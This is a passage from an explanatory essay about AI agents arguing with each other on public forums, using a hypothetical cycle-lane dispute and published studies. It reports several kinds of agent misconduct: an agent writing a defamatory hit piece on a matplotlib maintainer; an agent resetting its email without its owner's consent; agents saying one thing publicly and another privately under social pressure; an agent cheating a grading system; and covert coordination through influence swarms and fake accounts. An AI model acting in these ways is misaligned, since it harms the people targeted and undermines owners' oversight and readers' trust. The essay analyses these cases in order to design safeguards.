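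Jiang and colleagues also found that the share of harmful posts rose in busy hours and peaked at 66.71 percent on the afternoon of January 31. A single agent can have a large effect on such a figure, so the rise may not mean that agents in general were growing angrier. One agent, Hackerclaw, published 4,535 nearly identical posts with slogans such as "No more humans", often seconds apart. It posted more and more, but it wasn't arguing with another agent.

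Moltbook's threads are a poor place to look for two-sided escalation because an agent that is attacked there usually never returns to the thread. Shekkizhar and Earle found that 95 percent of comments answered the original post and only 5 percent answered another comment. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 91.4 percent of posts with comments had none from their own author.

### When something is at stake

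Moltbook's agents mostly had nothing to win, so the low rate of conflict there is weak evidence of what Ana's and Ben's agents would do. Those two agents have a reason to return to the thread, and their owners may also have chosen stubborn settings, since less cooperative agents had more influence in the budget experiments by Anthis and colleagues.

Whether agents return to a thread can also change with their instructions. Moltbook's checklist for agents did not include checking for replies to their own posts until a redesign around March 1, which made this the top priority. Authors were no more likely to take part in their own threads in the four days of data that followed, but that is a short test. A forum that wants livelier discussion has reason to keep encouraging agents to return, and if it succeeds, it will also make longer quarrels possible.

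The best-documented case of an agent escalating a dispute happened elsewhere, in February 2026. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. The project requires a human who understands any new code to be involved in submitting it. An agent called MJ Rathbun, apparently running on OpenClaw, proposed a small performance improvement. According to Willison (2026), it was responding to an issue the project had labelled as a good first task. Shambaugh closed the request as a matter of routine.

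The agent responded with a link to a blog post it had written about Shambaugh. He recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent had looked through his past contributions and searched the web for personal information. In the post, the agent called him a hypocrite, attributed the rejection to insecurity and prejudice, and presented invented details as fact. A second post listed what the agent had "learned", including "Fight back" and that someone's history can be used against them. The agent later apologised in the project's thread and in another post, and continued to submit code to other projects.

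The agent's operator then came forward anonymously and, according to Shambaugh, called it a social experiment. The Decoder reports that the operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. Outsiders can't easily check this because the operator is anonymous.

After one refusal, the dispute moved from a minor code change to a named person's character, and from a project's website to the open web. Shambaugh answered calmly and wrote his reply in the thread mostly for other agents that might read it later. Only one agent was involved, so the case can't show what would have happened if a second agent had answered in the same tone as the first. It does show that an agent can make a dispute much more serious after nothing worse than a refusal. Ben's agent could do the same to Ana after one unwelcome reply, especially if it can search the web for her name.

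An exchange can also get out of control without any hostility. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave OpenClaw agents their own email accounts and access to the chat service Discord, and invited twenty researchers to try to break them over two weeks in February. One agent, told to check email and reply when appropriate, answered the same messages repeatedly because nothing specified when it was finished. Over several days of revisions, the team had the agent devise a way to track its replies, and finally restricted it to unread messages. Shapira and colleagues report other loops of repeated actions and uncontrolled use of computing resources.

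In the same study, a researcher asked an agent called Ash, which belonged to someone else, to keep a secret, then pressed it to delete the email containing the secret. Ash had no tool for deleting messages. After repeated pressure, it proposed a "nuclear" option, resetting its email setup, and did so after the researcher approved it twice. Ash lost access to its mail. The stakes rose through a series of polite requests, and Ash's owner had not agreed to any of it. Shapira and colleagues were looking for vulnerabilities, so their cases show that such failures happen but not how often.

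Gossip could also make a dispute grow. People face some checks when they gossip. The listener may know the person and object, the speaker may lose friends if the story is false, and both may meet the subject the next day. An agent that repeats a rumour to another agent faces none of these checks. Each retelling can also add a detail that makes the story more complete, and the next agent can't tell which details are new. If this argument is right, gossip between bots would get steadily worse, and the person it concerns might never find out.

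Shambaugh asks what would happen if a future employer had a chatbot review his application and the chatbot found the agent's post. Shapira and colleagues report that agents in their experiment shared libellous claims with each other. This is evidence that agents pass on damaging stories, but not that the stories grow as they spread. Many would probably die out, judging by Moltbook, where most comments have nothing to do with what came before and the agents seem to have no lasting social memory. A rumour would last mainly where someone had stored it, such as in an agent's memory file or on a web page. The attack on Shambaugh was on a web page from the start, so it could harm him even if no agent repeated it.

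### Stopping an argument

Forum owners could limit how often or how quickly agents reply. The choice matters because speed limits don't always stop disputes. Wikipedia already required bots to wait about ten seconds between edits, but this did not stop the dispute between AnomieBOT and CyberBot II. Two slower bots, Mathbot and FrescoBot, changed the format of the same links back and forth for two and a half years. FrescoBot ran only every month or two, so any reasonable speed limit would have allowed this.

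Limiting how many times two accounts can answer each other in one place would work better. On English Wikipedia, only 1.46 percent of bots' reverts in articles were part of a series in which a pair reverted each other more than twice on the same page, so a rule that stopped a pair after two reverts would have left at least 98.5 percent of the reverts alone. It would still have blocked some routine work, such as adding and removing the notices on pages that administrators often lock.

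In the high street case, the forum might allow each agent five replies to the other in a thread. Agents respond to limits that software enforces, and this one would have prevented the night of three hundred messages. But it would also have cut off a long exchange that was going well, and it would not prevent an attack like the one on Shambaugh, which took only a single post on the agent's own blog.

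Cooling-off periods seem less promising, at least if they work as they do for people. A person who waits until morning may be less angry and may have forgotten the wording of the insult. An agent that returns twelve hours later rereads the same thread under the same instructions, so it has little reason to write anything different. Mathbot and FrescoBot often had weeks between rounds, but their dispute never eased because their programs had not changed.

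A delay can still help if it gives people time to step in. MJ Rathbun's operator claims not to have read the attack before it went online. If the agent had held the post for a day and sent the operator a copy, the operator could have cancelled it. A forum that imposes a twelve-hour pause should therefore notify both principals when the pause begins, or the pause will only prolong the quarrel.

An agent could also have a duty to stop, but the email loop shows why that duty needs a precise condition. "Reply when appropriate" failed because the agent had to decide each time what was appropriate, whereas "answer only unread messages" gave it something it could check. An instruction to stop when a debate is no longer productive would probably also be too vague. Ana could instead tell her agent to stop after three replies to the same opponent, or as soon as it has no new evidence to cite.

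If only one side has this duty, however, the other side gets the last word. Going last was an advantage in Anthis and colleagues' experiment, and residents may read an agent's silence as a concession. The forum could avoid this by closing the exchange to both agents at once. It could also let each agent leave a short final note, saying, for example, that Ana still supports the lane and that her agent will not reply again.

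Handing a dispute back to the people responsible for the agents has worked best. The bot fights that Geiger and Halfaker describe ended when people intervened. CyberBot II's developer switched the bot off, fixed the bug and restarted it. The developer of FrescoBot's opponent changed the program after somebody raised the matter on a discussion page. Another dispute, over Mathbot, was a real disagreement between groups of editors about which links belonged in its lists of mathematics topics. Dozens of editors argued for two months and wrote about 17,500 words before they agreed that the bot would follow the general rules in articles and keep a separate list elsewhere.

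The last example also shows the drawbacks of handing a dispute back to humans. It takes up time that the principals were using agents to save, and the human argument became personal for some of those involved. If every disagreement goes back to Ana and Ben, there is little point in having agents. The forum could hand back only disputes that reach the reply limit or turn to a named person's conduct. Agents may be poor judges of when to hand a dispute back. Shapira and colleagues concluded that their agents could carry out tasks but could not reliably recognise when to defer to their owners. Software can count replies without relying on the agent's judgment, but deciding whether a message is a personal accusation is harder to automate.

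Wikipedia also had rules that let editors return disputes to the people behind the bots. A group of editors approved each bot in advance for a specific task, the operator had to answer complaints, and any administrator could block a bot that malfunctioned. Shambaugh, by contrast, had to publish an appeal asking the unknown operator to contact him. To return arguments to the agents' principals, a forum would need a working contact for each agent before its first post, even if it kept the names private.

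Forums could require a principal's approval before an agent publishes a new accusation about a named person, while letting agents argue about parking spaces on their own. Approval would have to come first because a correction the next morning is not much use to Ben if his agent has already accused Ana of lying in front of a few hundred neighbours. This rule would have covered the matplotlib attack only if the agent's own software had enforced it, because no forum controlled the blog.

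## Do opposing agents give in to each other?

On the second evening of the high street thread, Ana's agent might write that Ben's agent has made a fair point and that the council should probably keep the parking spaces. Residents would see the lane's advocate agreeing with its opponent, and many would conclude that the case for parking is strong.

Whether an agent should give in depends on its reason for doing so. If Ben's agent had produced figures showing that shops lost trade on a similar street, and Ana's agent had no answer, then Ana's agent was persuaded. An agent conforms when it adopts another's stated position because of social pressure, such as the number or standing of its opponents, rather than because of the argument. If Ana's agent conforms, she loses her advocate even though her case hasn't been refuted. The residents are also misled, because they treat the agreement as a second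 piece of evidence when it only repeats the first.

It is hard to tell from outside whether an agent has been persuaded or has just given in, partly because following others can be sensible. An agent that adds up a column of figures and finds that three others got a different total has some reason to doubt its own. Experimenters can learn more than readers by using questions with known answers or by asking an agent again where its opponents won't see the reply.

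### Switching from right to wrong

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) studied multi-agent debate in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*. In each debate, three agents answered a question alone, then went through two rounds of reading each other's answers and reasoning and answering again. The majority decided the group's answer. The researchers tested ten combinations of three small models on questions about common sense, general knowledge and school mathematics.

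On the common-sense questions, all ten groups were less accurate after the debate than before it. A group of one Llama and two Mistral models had the largest drop on any subject, from 40 to 28 percent on general knowledge. Some groups improved, mainly in mathematics, but more agents switched from a right answer to a wrong one than the reverse. Agents were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent shared it.

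Wynn and colleagues then tried to make the agents more accurate with a new prompt, which promised a fixed payoff for each correct answer and told them to maximise their total. This did not significantly reduce switches from right to wrong answers, and in many cases the switches increased. One possible reason is that an agent trying to be accurate will follow the majority if it overrates the majority's view as evidence. Both prompts also asked for "an updated answer", which may have encouraged changes. The models are weak by current standards, so the rates may not apply to newer ones, but telling Ana's agent to be accurate evidently won't reliably stop it from abandoning a right answer.

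Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, had agents debate logic puzzles about characters who lie or tell the truth. Agents that started in a wrong majority corrected themselves in 3.6 to 34.4 percent of cases, depending on the model. Agents in a minority were better at keeping a right answer than at correcting a wrong one, so some apparent resistance to pressure may be attachment to a first answer. Agents that followed arguments another model had rated as sound reached the right answer more than 90 percent of the time. Sound arguments lead to right answers almost by definition in a logic puzzle, but the result still suggests judging a concession by the argument that came before it.

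Agreement after such an exchange carries less evidence than the number of agents suggests. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, compared three debating copies of a model with three copies that reconsidered the same questions alone. They expressed the difference as a number of effectively independent voters,

n = 3 / (1 + 2ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between the agents' being right or wrong. If their errors are unrelated, ρ is 0 and the three count as three. If they are always right or wrong together, ρ is 1 and they count as one. After twelve rounds on questions where they had first disagreed, the debaters counted as 1.02 to 1.07 voters and the agents working alone as 1.70 to 2.10. In shorter debates, unanimous wrong answers were also 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more common than among agents working alone.

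Deference to a person can spread between agents in a similar way. In *Too Polite to Disagree*, Kasprova, Parulekar and colleagues (2026) had a user assert a wrong answer to six models. Over several rounds, the models saw each other's verdicts and could reply only "correct" or "incorrect", so they exchanged no arguments. Accuracy fell as the rounds went on. When each agent also received a ranking of its peers by how readily they agreed with users, the majority's final accuracy was 10.5 percentage points higher than without the ranking. The study measured agreement with the user, not with the other agents. On the town forum, a councillor might post a mistaken cost figure. If one compliant agent accepts it, the others then see both the councillor and an agent endorsing it.

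Training models to be agreeable to users seems to explain only part of their tendency to yield to peers. Kumarappan and Mujoo, in *Not Just RLHF*, found the same tendency in models that had not yet had this training, and concluded that the training partly reduces it.

### Giving in while keeping the premise

Ni and Zou (2026) asked in *Silent Dissent* whether an agent that gives in has changed its mind or only what it says. They used questions that take two steps, such as naming the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands. To answer "Madrid", a model has to work out "Spain", which nobody in the conversation writes. The model answered once alone, then again after three scripted agents had all given the same wrong answer, much as actors did in Solomon Asch's conformity experiments on people in the 1950s.

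At that moment the researchers examined the model's internal activity with a tool that translates it into words the model is disposed to produce. They measured how often the unstated premise ("Spain") was among the top 100 words and subtracted the rate for an unrelated premise. A score of 0 means no trace above chance, and 1 is the maximum. They repeated the test with the model's first answer hidden from it.

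| Model | Gave in, first answer visible | Gave in, first answer hidden | Premise score, visible | Premise score, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 36% | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 71% | 0.03 | 0.25 |

The premise scores cover only the agents that gave in. In three of the four models, these agents still represented the premise of their original answer while stating the majority's answer. In Llama, this was clear only when the agent's first answer was hidden.

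This doesn't show that the agents still believed their first answers, because a model may work out the premise again whenever it reads the question. A low score doesn't show a change of mind either, because the score fell to nearly zero in three models when a coordinator ordered the agents to state a particular answer, although nobody had given them a reason to reconsider. Ni and Zou also tried strengthening the original premise inside agents that had given in. This brought back the original answer in up to 41 percent of cases in the smaller Qwen model and 19 percent in the larger, compared with 8 and 9 percent for an unrelated premise. It had no such effect in the other two models.

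A forum can't inspect agents' internal activity, but it can affect whether they see their own earlier answers. The smaller Qwen model gave in far more often when its first answer was hidden, although Llama gave in less often. An agent that doesn't remember its earlier argument and reads only the latest replies is in much the same position as the models whose first answers were hidden.

The number of opponents also mattered. A single scripted agent stating the wrong answer swayed the models in at most 10 percent of cases. Ana's agent is therefore probably less likely to give in to Ben's agent alone than to several agents that appear to speak for different shopkeepers. This gives the company behind Ben's agent a reason to run more agents.

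### A public answer and a private one

All these experiments used factual questions or puzzles, and none gave the agents a relationship to protect. Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues (2026) added such a relationship in *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching*. Two agents discussed a yes-or-no decision for five rounds, in roles that gave them reasons to disagree. They played members of a promotion committee, campaigners deciding whether to endorse a climate bill, or academics deciding whether to submit a manuscript.

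At every turn, each agent wrote a public statement, which the other agent could read, and an off-the-record statement, which the prompt described as confidential and which never entered the conversation. Both statements began with a decision, such as "endorse" or "do not endorse", so the researchers could count how often an agent's public and off-the-record decisions differed.

The researchers then varied the relationship between the agents. One version added nothing to the roles. Two gave the first agent extra reasons to stay true to its role. Two more made it harder for that agent to disagree, either because of the pair's past, such as an earlier favour, or because it would depend on the other agent in future. None of the prompts included an instruction to agree, persuade or win. Ten models, three scenarios, five versions and five repeats gave 750 runs.

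Without added pressure, the first agent's public and private decisions differed in 2.8 percent of turns. When the agent stood to lose something by disagreeing, they differed in 39.9 percent. Extra text in the prompt can't explain the increase, because the figure was only 0.5 percent when the added text supported the agent's role. The second agent was under no such pressure, and its rate stayed at 0.6 percent.

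Models differed very widely around the average. The table shows how often the first agent's two decisions differed under each kind of pressure, and how often each decision matched its counterpart's public position when the pressure came from the future.

| Model | Gap, past tie | Gap, future tie | Agreed publicly, future tie | Agreed privately, future tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.3% | 9.3% | 36.0% | 26.7% |
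| GPT-OSS-120B | 13.3% | 12.0% | 33.3% | 21.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 20.0% | 21.3% | 10.7% | 26.7% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 25.3% | 9.3% | 33.3% | 26.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 30.7% | 0.0% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 37.3% | 8.0% | 33.3% | 25.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 60.0% | 66.7% | 100.0% | 33.3% |
| GLM-5 | 82.7% | 53.3% | 78.7% | 25.3% |
| Grok 4 | 85.3% | 70.7% | 77.3% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0% | 90.7% | 97.3% | 6.7% |

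An agent can give in to its counterpart even when the gap between its public and private agreement is small. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had no gap under future pressure, but it agreed with its counterpart in a third of turns, both publicly and privately. Claude Opus 4.6 had a small gap under both kinds of pressure, yet its public agreement rose from 1.3 percent without pressure to 36.0 percent, and most of that rise also appeared in private. For a principal, this is no better than a large gap, because the agent has given up the position either way.

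Some agents said privately that they had taken their public position for social reasons. One explained that it had "publicly aligned with the committee to maintain momentum and honor my sponsor's influence", though it still judged the evidence for promotion insufficient. Agents under no added pressure sometimes had private doubts too. Claude Opus 4.6, playing the chair who wanted the climate bill endorsed, conceded off the record that its proposed compromise was "weaker than I've made it sound publicly".

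The study has several limits. Both agents in a run used the same model, whereas Ana's and Ben's may well use different ones. The researchers assigned the roles, and the agents played people with careers of their own instead of speaking for an absent principal. An agent with clear instructions from Ana might be less likely to give in. The private statement also doesn't show what a model believes, as Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues stress. It is a second text written for a different audience, and a model may produce a junior colleague's misgivings because such a character would express them in confidence.

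Even so, the public decision often depended on who could see it, though nobody had asked for that. Suppose Ana's agent has a note in its memory that Ben's bakery sponsors her cycling club. The agent might soften its case to protect the sponsorship, even though Ana cares more about getting the lane.

Agents can privately agree with a claim more than they admit, so readers can't correct for the gap by assuming hidden disagreement. In *Believed but Not Said* (2026), a few attackers pushed a false answer in discussions among ten agents, and the other agents gave that answer in private far more often than they endorsed it in the chat. Those that still gave the true answer in private publicly rejected the false one in only 61.9 percent of their turns. In the rest they stayed silent, hedged or went along, so an agent's silence in a thread is weak evidence of which side it would take.

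### When a concession is legitimate

Ana's agent can concede either a factual claim or Ana's position. Suppose it wrote that no shop on a comparable street lost trade after a lane opened, and Ben's agent links to a council survey showing that two did. Ana's agent should check the survey and withdraw the claim without waiting for her. A false statement made on her behalf doesn't help her, and it misleads residents until it is withdrawn.

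If Ben's agent instead proposes that the lane stop short of the bakery, facts can't settle whether Ana's agent should agree. Ana would accept the shorter lane, but she has never told her agent so, and if it agreed it would be right only by luck. If she were against the idea, the councillors might already be treating it as a settled compromise by the time she objected. The agent can admit that its argument about trade has failed, but Ana should decide whether she still wants the whole lane for the sake of the school junction.

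An agent can test a change of mind by asking whether the same argument would have moved it if a single stranger had made it. The number of agents repeating the argument shouldn't matter, and neither should Ana's ties to Ben. An opponent's record of being right is a better reason for trust, and models seem to give it weight. Batra and colleagues gave three models different descriptions of a message's source, and the source's stated track record affected the models' answers more than its status did. A professor with a poor record had less influence than a source with no description. On a forum, however, anyone can claim a good record.

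### Rules for conceding

A forum could ask agents to mark their concessions. Ana's agent would write that it withdraws its claim about trade, link to the survey that changed its answer, and add that Ana still supports the lane. Otherwise a resident who joins on Thursday may think Ana's side had made the weaker case all along. The forum could provide a form for concessions and list them at the top of the thread, though software would often miss an agent that changed its position without using the form.

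The agent should also say why it changed its position, even though the reason it gives may not be the real one. Batra and colleagues stopped models after they had read their peers' messages but before they had written any reasoning. Among answers that changed during debate, 48.5 to 65.4 percent were already settled at that point, compared with 12.6 to 35.4 percent when agents reconsidered alone. The explanations that followed may often have justified a choice already made. A stated reason is still useful because residents can check it against the council survey. "Ben's agent makes a fair point" gives them nothing to check, and the forum could refuse to accept it as a reason.

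Each agent could also post its principal's opening position, which the forum would keep visible. Sheshanarayana, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Consensus*, tested something similar with nine models and 480 decisions about matters such as hiring and content moderation. Four agents decided alone, then read comments that hinted at what the group thought. Accuracy fell in every model, by 12.7 to 47.8 percentage points. When the agents instead saw the others' initial decisions, 62 to 100 percent of those that had abandoned a right answer returned to it. Most of the recorded decisions were right, so the agents may merely have followed a majority that happened to be correct. In Ana's case, the record would simply remind her agent what she asked for and let residents see which side had changed its position.

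An agent should ask its principal before giving up any part of the principal's position. Anthis and colleagues gave their agents a similar rule. Ana's agent could reply that it will ask her about the shorter lane and answer by the following evening. The deadline matters because people have also long said "I'll have to ask" to stall a negotiation.

Strict rules on conceding could make agents more stubborn, and stubbornness was already an advantage in that team's budget experiments. If agents needed approval only to change their position, they could still correct factual errors at once. Ben's agent, for example, should be able to admit that it misread a traffic count without asking him first.

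## Can agents that look independent be working together?

By the third evening, ten agents in the high street thread have posted that the cycle lane would reduce shops' trade. A resident who sees ten accounts make the same claim will probably take it more seriously than if only Ben's agent had made it. Whether she should depends on why the ten agree, which she can't tell from the thread.

One principal may control all ten accounts. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack, which *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines as a single agent posing as many distinct parties. The agents may also have different principals but have coordinated secretly. Or they may never have been in contact, and agree because they run on the same language model, which tends to give similar answers to similar questions. Agreement that comes only from a shared model can mislead the resident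 about as badly as collusion, though it isn't collusion because nobody has hidden anything.

### What the reader loses

Suppose the resident starts with even odds that the lane would hurt trade, and each independent voice saying so doubles the odds. Ten independent voices raise the odds to 1,024 to 1 (2¹⁰), a probability above 99.9 percent. If one principal runs all ten accounts, the resident has heard only one independent voice, and her odds should be only 2 to 1, or 67 percent. They should be lower still if that principal would have made the claim regardless of the facts, as a paid campaigner would.

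Usually she won't know which of these situations she is in, and even a slight suspicion removes most of the evidence. Say that an independent voice makes the claim two times in three if it is true and one time in three if it is false. Ten independent voices would then all make a true claim less than 2 percent of the time, whereas ten accounts with one principal always agree. If she thought beforehand that there was a 1 percent chance of a single principal, the odds after hearing all ten are

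(0.99 × (2/3)¹⁰ + 0.01 × 2/3) / (0.99 × (1/3)¹⁰ + 0.01 × 1/3) ≈ 7

to 1, down from 1,024. Ten real shopkeepers with independent evidence would therefore struggle to convince a mildly suspicious reader. They have as much reason as anyone to want a rule against fake accounts.

For agents that share a model, the loss depends on how often they are right or wrong together. If r is the correlation between any two of them, n voices are worth

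n / (1 + (n − 1) r)

independent ones. This is the general form of the calculation that Batra and colleagues applied to three debaters. With r = 0.5, the 54 opinions in the Habermolt deliberation where most agents opened with the same words would count as 54/27.5, or about two. Adding more agents would barely help, because the total can never exceed 1/r.

The value of 0.5 is illustrative. Nobody has measured r for those agents, and their similar wording doesn't establish it. Batra and colleagues' results for three copies of a model, each working alone, imply values between about 0.2 and 0.4. In that range, 54 voices would count as roughly two to five independent ones. Those results come from questions on which the copies initially disagreed, so the correlation on ordinary questions may be higher.

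Readers also rarely know which agents share a model. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that only 1.5 percent of Moltbook profiles named their model. Of those, 89 percent named Claude, but we can infer little about the rest from such a small, self-selected group.

Collusion between opponents could do more damage per account than any of this. When Ana's agent admits that the lane would hurt trade, the resident has good reason to give the admission extra weight because it goes against Ana's interest. But if the two agents had privately traded that admission for Ben's agent dropping another point, they would have faked an especially persuasive kind of evidence.

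### Swarms of personas

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) warns that networks of agents could fake agreement on a large scale. It defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have persistent identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying their tone and content, adapt to people's responses in real time, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. Older bot networks mostly repeated the same message, but a swarm could give each account its own history and style, so that readers would mistake one campaign for many unconnected people.

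The article is mostly a forecast, and it includes a reason for caution. In Russia's 2016 Twitter campaign, 1 percent of users saw 70 percent of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues reply that people ran that campaign by hand, which limited its speed and made it hard to adjust. AI removes those limits, but that doesn't show that a campaign run by AI would be more persuasive.

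AI companies have since described real campaigns. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers nine influence operations that used its models. In one, a French advertising agency ran about 70 fake news sites, a matching set of X accounts, and more than 250 other accounts that posted comments. The agency published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages and took different political sides for different clients. In another, an Istanbul company managed about a thousand fake X accounts, aimed mainly at Malaysian politics. Anthropic found no evidence that either network had reached a real audience beyond its own accounts.

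OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a campaign in which operators, probably in China, posed as Americans from a variety of backgrounds and posted that data centers were raising household electricity bills. OpenAI has a stake in that debate, and it acknowledges that the campaign exploited existing public concerns. Most of the posts it identified drew little or no response.

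These failures are only mildly reassuring. Anthropic often catches an operation while people are still building it, and neither company can observe campaigns that run on other developers' models. People also directed much of the work, so the cases are weak evidence about agents that run by themselves. Most importantly, a campaign on X has to attract an audience, whereas the town forum already has one. If the company behind Ben's agent adds six accounts to the thread, every reader will see them.

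The accounts would not need to communicate. Anthropic reports that some operations kept their doctrine in shared files, so the people producing content "never needed to coordinate with or even know one another". In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) tested how much agents need to know about each other to act as a team. They simulated a social network of 50 agents and told ten of them to promote a political candidate and a hashtag. In one version, the ten campaigners knew only the goal. In another, they also knew who their teammates were. In the last, they met every five steps to review results and agree on tactics.

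| Measure | Goal only | Teammates known | Joint planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of campaigners' re-shares that went to teammates | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Share of their comments that went to teammates | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Similarity of campaigners' posts | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Share of original posts with the hashtag | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| Re-shares by ordinary agents, per campaign post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |

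When the campaigners knew who their teammates were, they supported each other about as much as when they planned together, although planning still helped the hashtag spread further. Ben's operator could therefore get most of the benefit of a secret meeting by adding a list of allies to each agent's instructions.

The campaigners that knew only the goal already wrote very similar posts (ordinary agents scored about 0.62) and mostly re-shared each other. Seven agents whose owners separately told them to oppose the lane might look much the same, so similar posts and mutual support are poor evidence of secret contact. The experiment had only three runs per version, and the audience was also made up of language models, so the figures for reach don't show how people would respond.

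### Who is behind Moltbook's accounts?

The two best-known findings about who owns Moltbook's agents seem to contradict each other. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reported 88 agents per person, which the firm calculated from the forum's database after getting in through a security flaw at the end of January. At that time, anyone could register agents in a loop with no rate limit. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 106,916 X handles linked to agents, only eight of which were linked to more than one agent. They concluded that there were "no bot farms" and that each of these agents had its own human.

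The counts are compatible. Wiz divided all registrations by all owners, but an agent could register before anybody claimed it, so many of the 1.5 million registered agents may have had no owner on record. The average of 88 could also come from a few people registering enormous numbers of agents while most owners had one. The Passau team counted only agents with a linked handle, and its data continued into March.

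The Passau team's conclusion goes well beyond its data, however, because one person can open several X accounts. Someone who wants ten agents to look unrelated can link each to a different account, and the data would then show ten owners with one agent each. Many of the linked accounts look as if somebody opened them for this purpose. The median account had no followers, and 71.1 percent had neither a picture nor a description. But these accounts may instead belong to people who joined X only to claim an agent. Some handles clearly belong to real owners, since Luo and colleagues found that agents resembled the people behind their linked accounts. Wiz's count of 17,000 owners has a similar weakness, because one person can create several owner records.

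Other researchers looked for signs of common control in the agents' names. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) reports that 31 percent of 22,020 early agents belonged to groups of three or more with the same base name, the largest with 167 members. This figure probably overstates common control because the method ignored endings such as "bot" and "ai". One of the largest groups consisted of 125 agents with variants of "Gpt", a name that unrelated people could easily choose.

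*Agents in the Wild* (2026) found at least one sign of coordination in 13.7 percent of 27,270 agents. But one of the signs was commenting on one's own posts, which is normal in a discussion, and 1,183 agents did it. Another was posting identical text. The largest example was a command for minting a crypto token, which appeared 2,411 times under 136 names. One operator may have run all 136, or strangers may have copied the same command. Only twenty agents showed three or more signs.

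The timing of posts is stronger evidence of coordination. *When Agents Talk* (2026), a paper from 10a Labs, describes two spam campaigns on Moltbook that peaked at about 5,000 posts in one minute. Thousands of owners acting independently are very unlikely to have produced such a burst, so some people almost certainly controlled many accounts. Nobody has established how many people did so or what share of the agents they controlled.

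### Rules against hidden coordination

The town forum could allow each principal one declared voice per thread. If everyone obeyed, Ben could no longer appear as seven shopkeepers. The forum would have to count principals rather than operators, because seven real shopkeepers might all hire the same company. Their agents would then count as seven voices on whether shopkeepers want the lane, but might count as only one on whether it would reduce trade if the company gave them all the same study.

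The rule is hard to enforce while an account costs almost nothing, and an X handle doesn't prove that a separate person is behind it. Credentials that prove principals are distinct could help. Without them, the rule could make matters worse, because honest principals would limit themselves to one agent while residents trusted the remaining accounts more. The forum should not advertise "one person, one voice" unless it can check that this is true.

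Requiring agents to disclose common control would be less demanding. Each agent would name its operator and any other agents in the thread that share its operator or principal, and the forum would group them on the page. A resident would see that seven objections came from one company's agents, and could still read all seven. But if one company served most of the town, Ana's agent might appear in the same group as Ben's. The label should therefore distinguish a shared operator from a shared principal or shared campaign instructions.

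Dishonest operators will leave the label off, so the forum would also need to look for hidden groups. Schroeder and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring for unusual patterns of coordination, with public audits, rather than having platforms judge which posts are true. They concede that real grassroots campaigns come in bursts and that attackers will learn to imitate them. If Ana's cycling club emails its members on Tuesday, forty similar posts on Wednesday may be genuine. The forum should ask the operators to explain a suspicious pattern before it labels or removes anyone, because a false accusation of being a bot can discredit a real resident.

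The forum could require agents on opposite sides to communicate with each other only in the thread. It can turn off its own private messages, but it can't stop agents from communicating elsewhere. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that researchers found agents using public web pages to coordinate on tasks against their developer's intent. Wiz found 4,060 private message conversations in Moltbook's database, but did not report collusion in them.

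A complete ban would also prevent useful negotiation. Ana might accept a shorter lane only if Ben supports a safer junction, and neither may want to make the first offer in front of the councillors. The forum could permit private talks if both principals approve and a notice of the talks is posted in the thread. The agents would then have to publish any deal before posting again on the subject, so that they couldn't keep arguing in public about something they had already settled.

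Publishing logs of the agents' messages would let residents check whether this happened, but only if somebody reads them. In *Import AI 472*, Jack Clark describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents worked on 71 mathematics problems, using a public board, private messages and a shared library of accepted solutions. One agent found a way to cheat the grading system, and within 27 minutes cheating had spread through the library, which all the agents could read. About a quarter of the agents refused to cheat and tried to raise the alarm, but nobody was monitoring the channel for complaints, and the agents couldn't remove false solutions. The DeepMind researchers still recommend communication that people can audit. On the town forum, that would require a moderator with the time to read the logs and the authority to suspend an agent.

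Publishing agents' complete logs would expose too much private information. Wiz found passwords for other services in Moltbook's private messages, and an agent's memory may contain a person's medical history. The forum could instead publish the messages agents send each other, with personal details removed, and let a moderator inspect the agents' instructions if there is a complaint. Agents can coordinate by following a shared file without exchanging any messages, so a message log alone could miss it. The forum should also record the messages itself where it can, since an operator could edit its own log.

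None of these rules would help when honest agents agree because they share a model. The forum could instead avoid presenting the number of agents as a measure of support for a factual claim. It could list each piece of evidence once, with a link, at the top of the thread. If all ten agents relied on the same council survey, the resident would find one entry for the survey and could read it herself.

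## Does watching agents argue help bystanders find the truth?

A resident who opens the council survey still has to work out what it shows, and Ana's and Ben's agents will tell her different things. Some AI researchers hope hearing both sides can help a person in her position. In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a weaker judge, either a person or a smaller model. They assumed that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

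Suppose Ben's agent writes that a similar lane ruined the shops in a neighbouring town. If this is false, the agent will need more false statements to support it, such as claims about which shops closed and when. Ana's agent only has to expose one of them, for example by showing that a shop closed a year before the lane opened. The resident doesn't need to know anything about retail to compare two dates. If most disputes worked like this, she could learn from debaters who know far more than she does.

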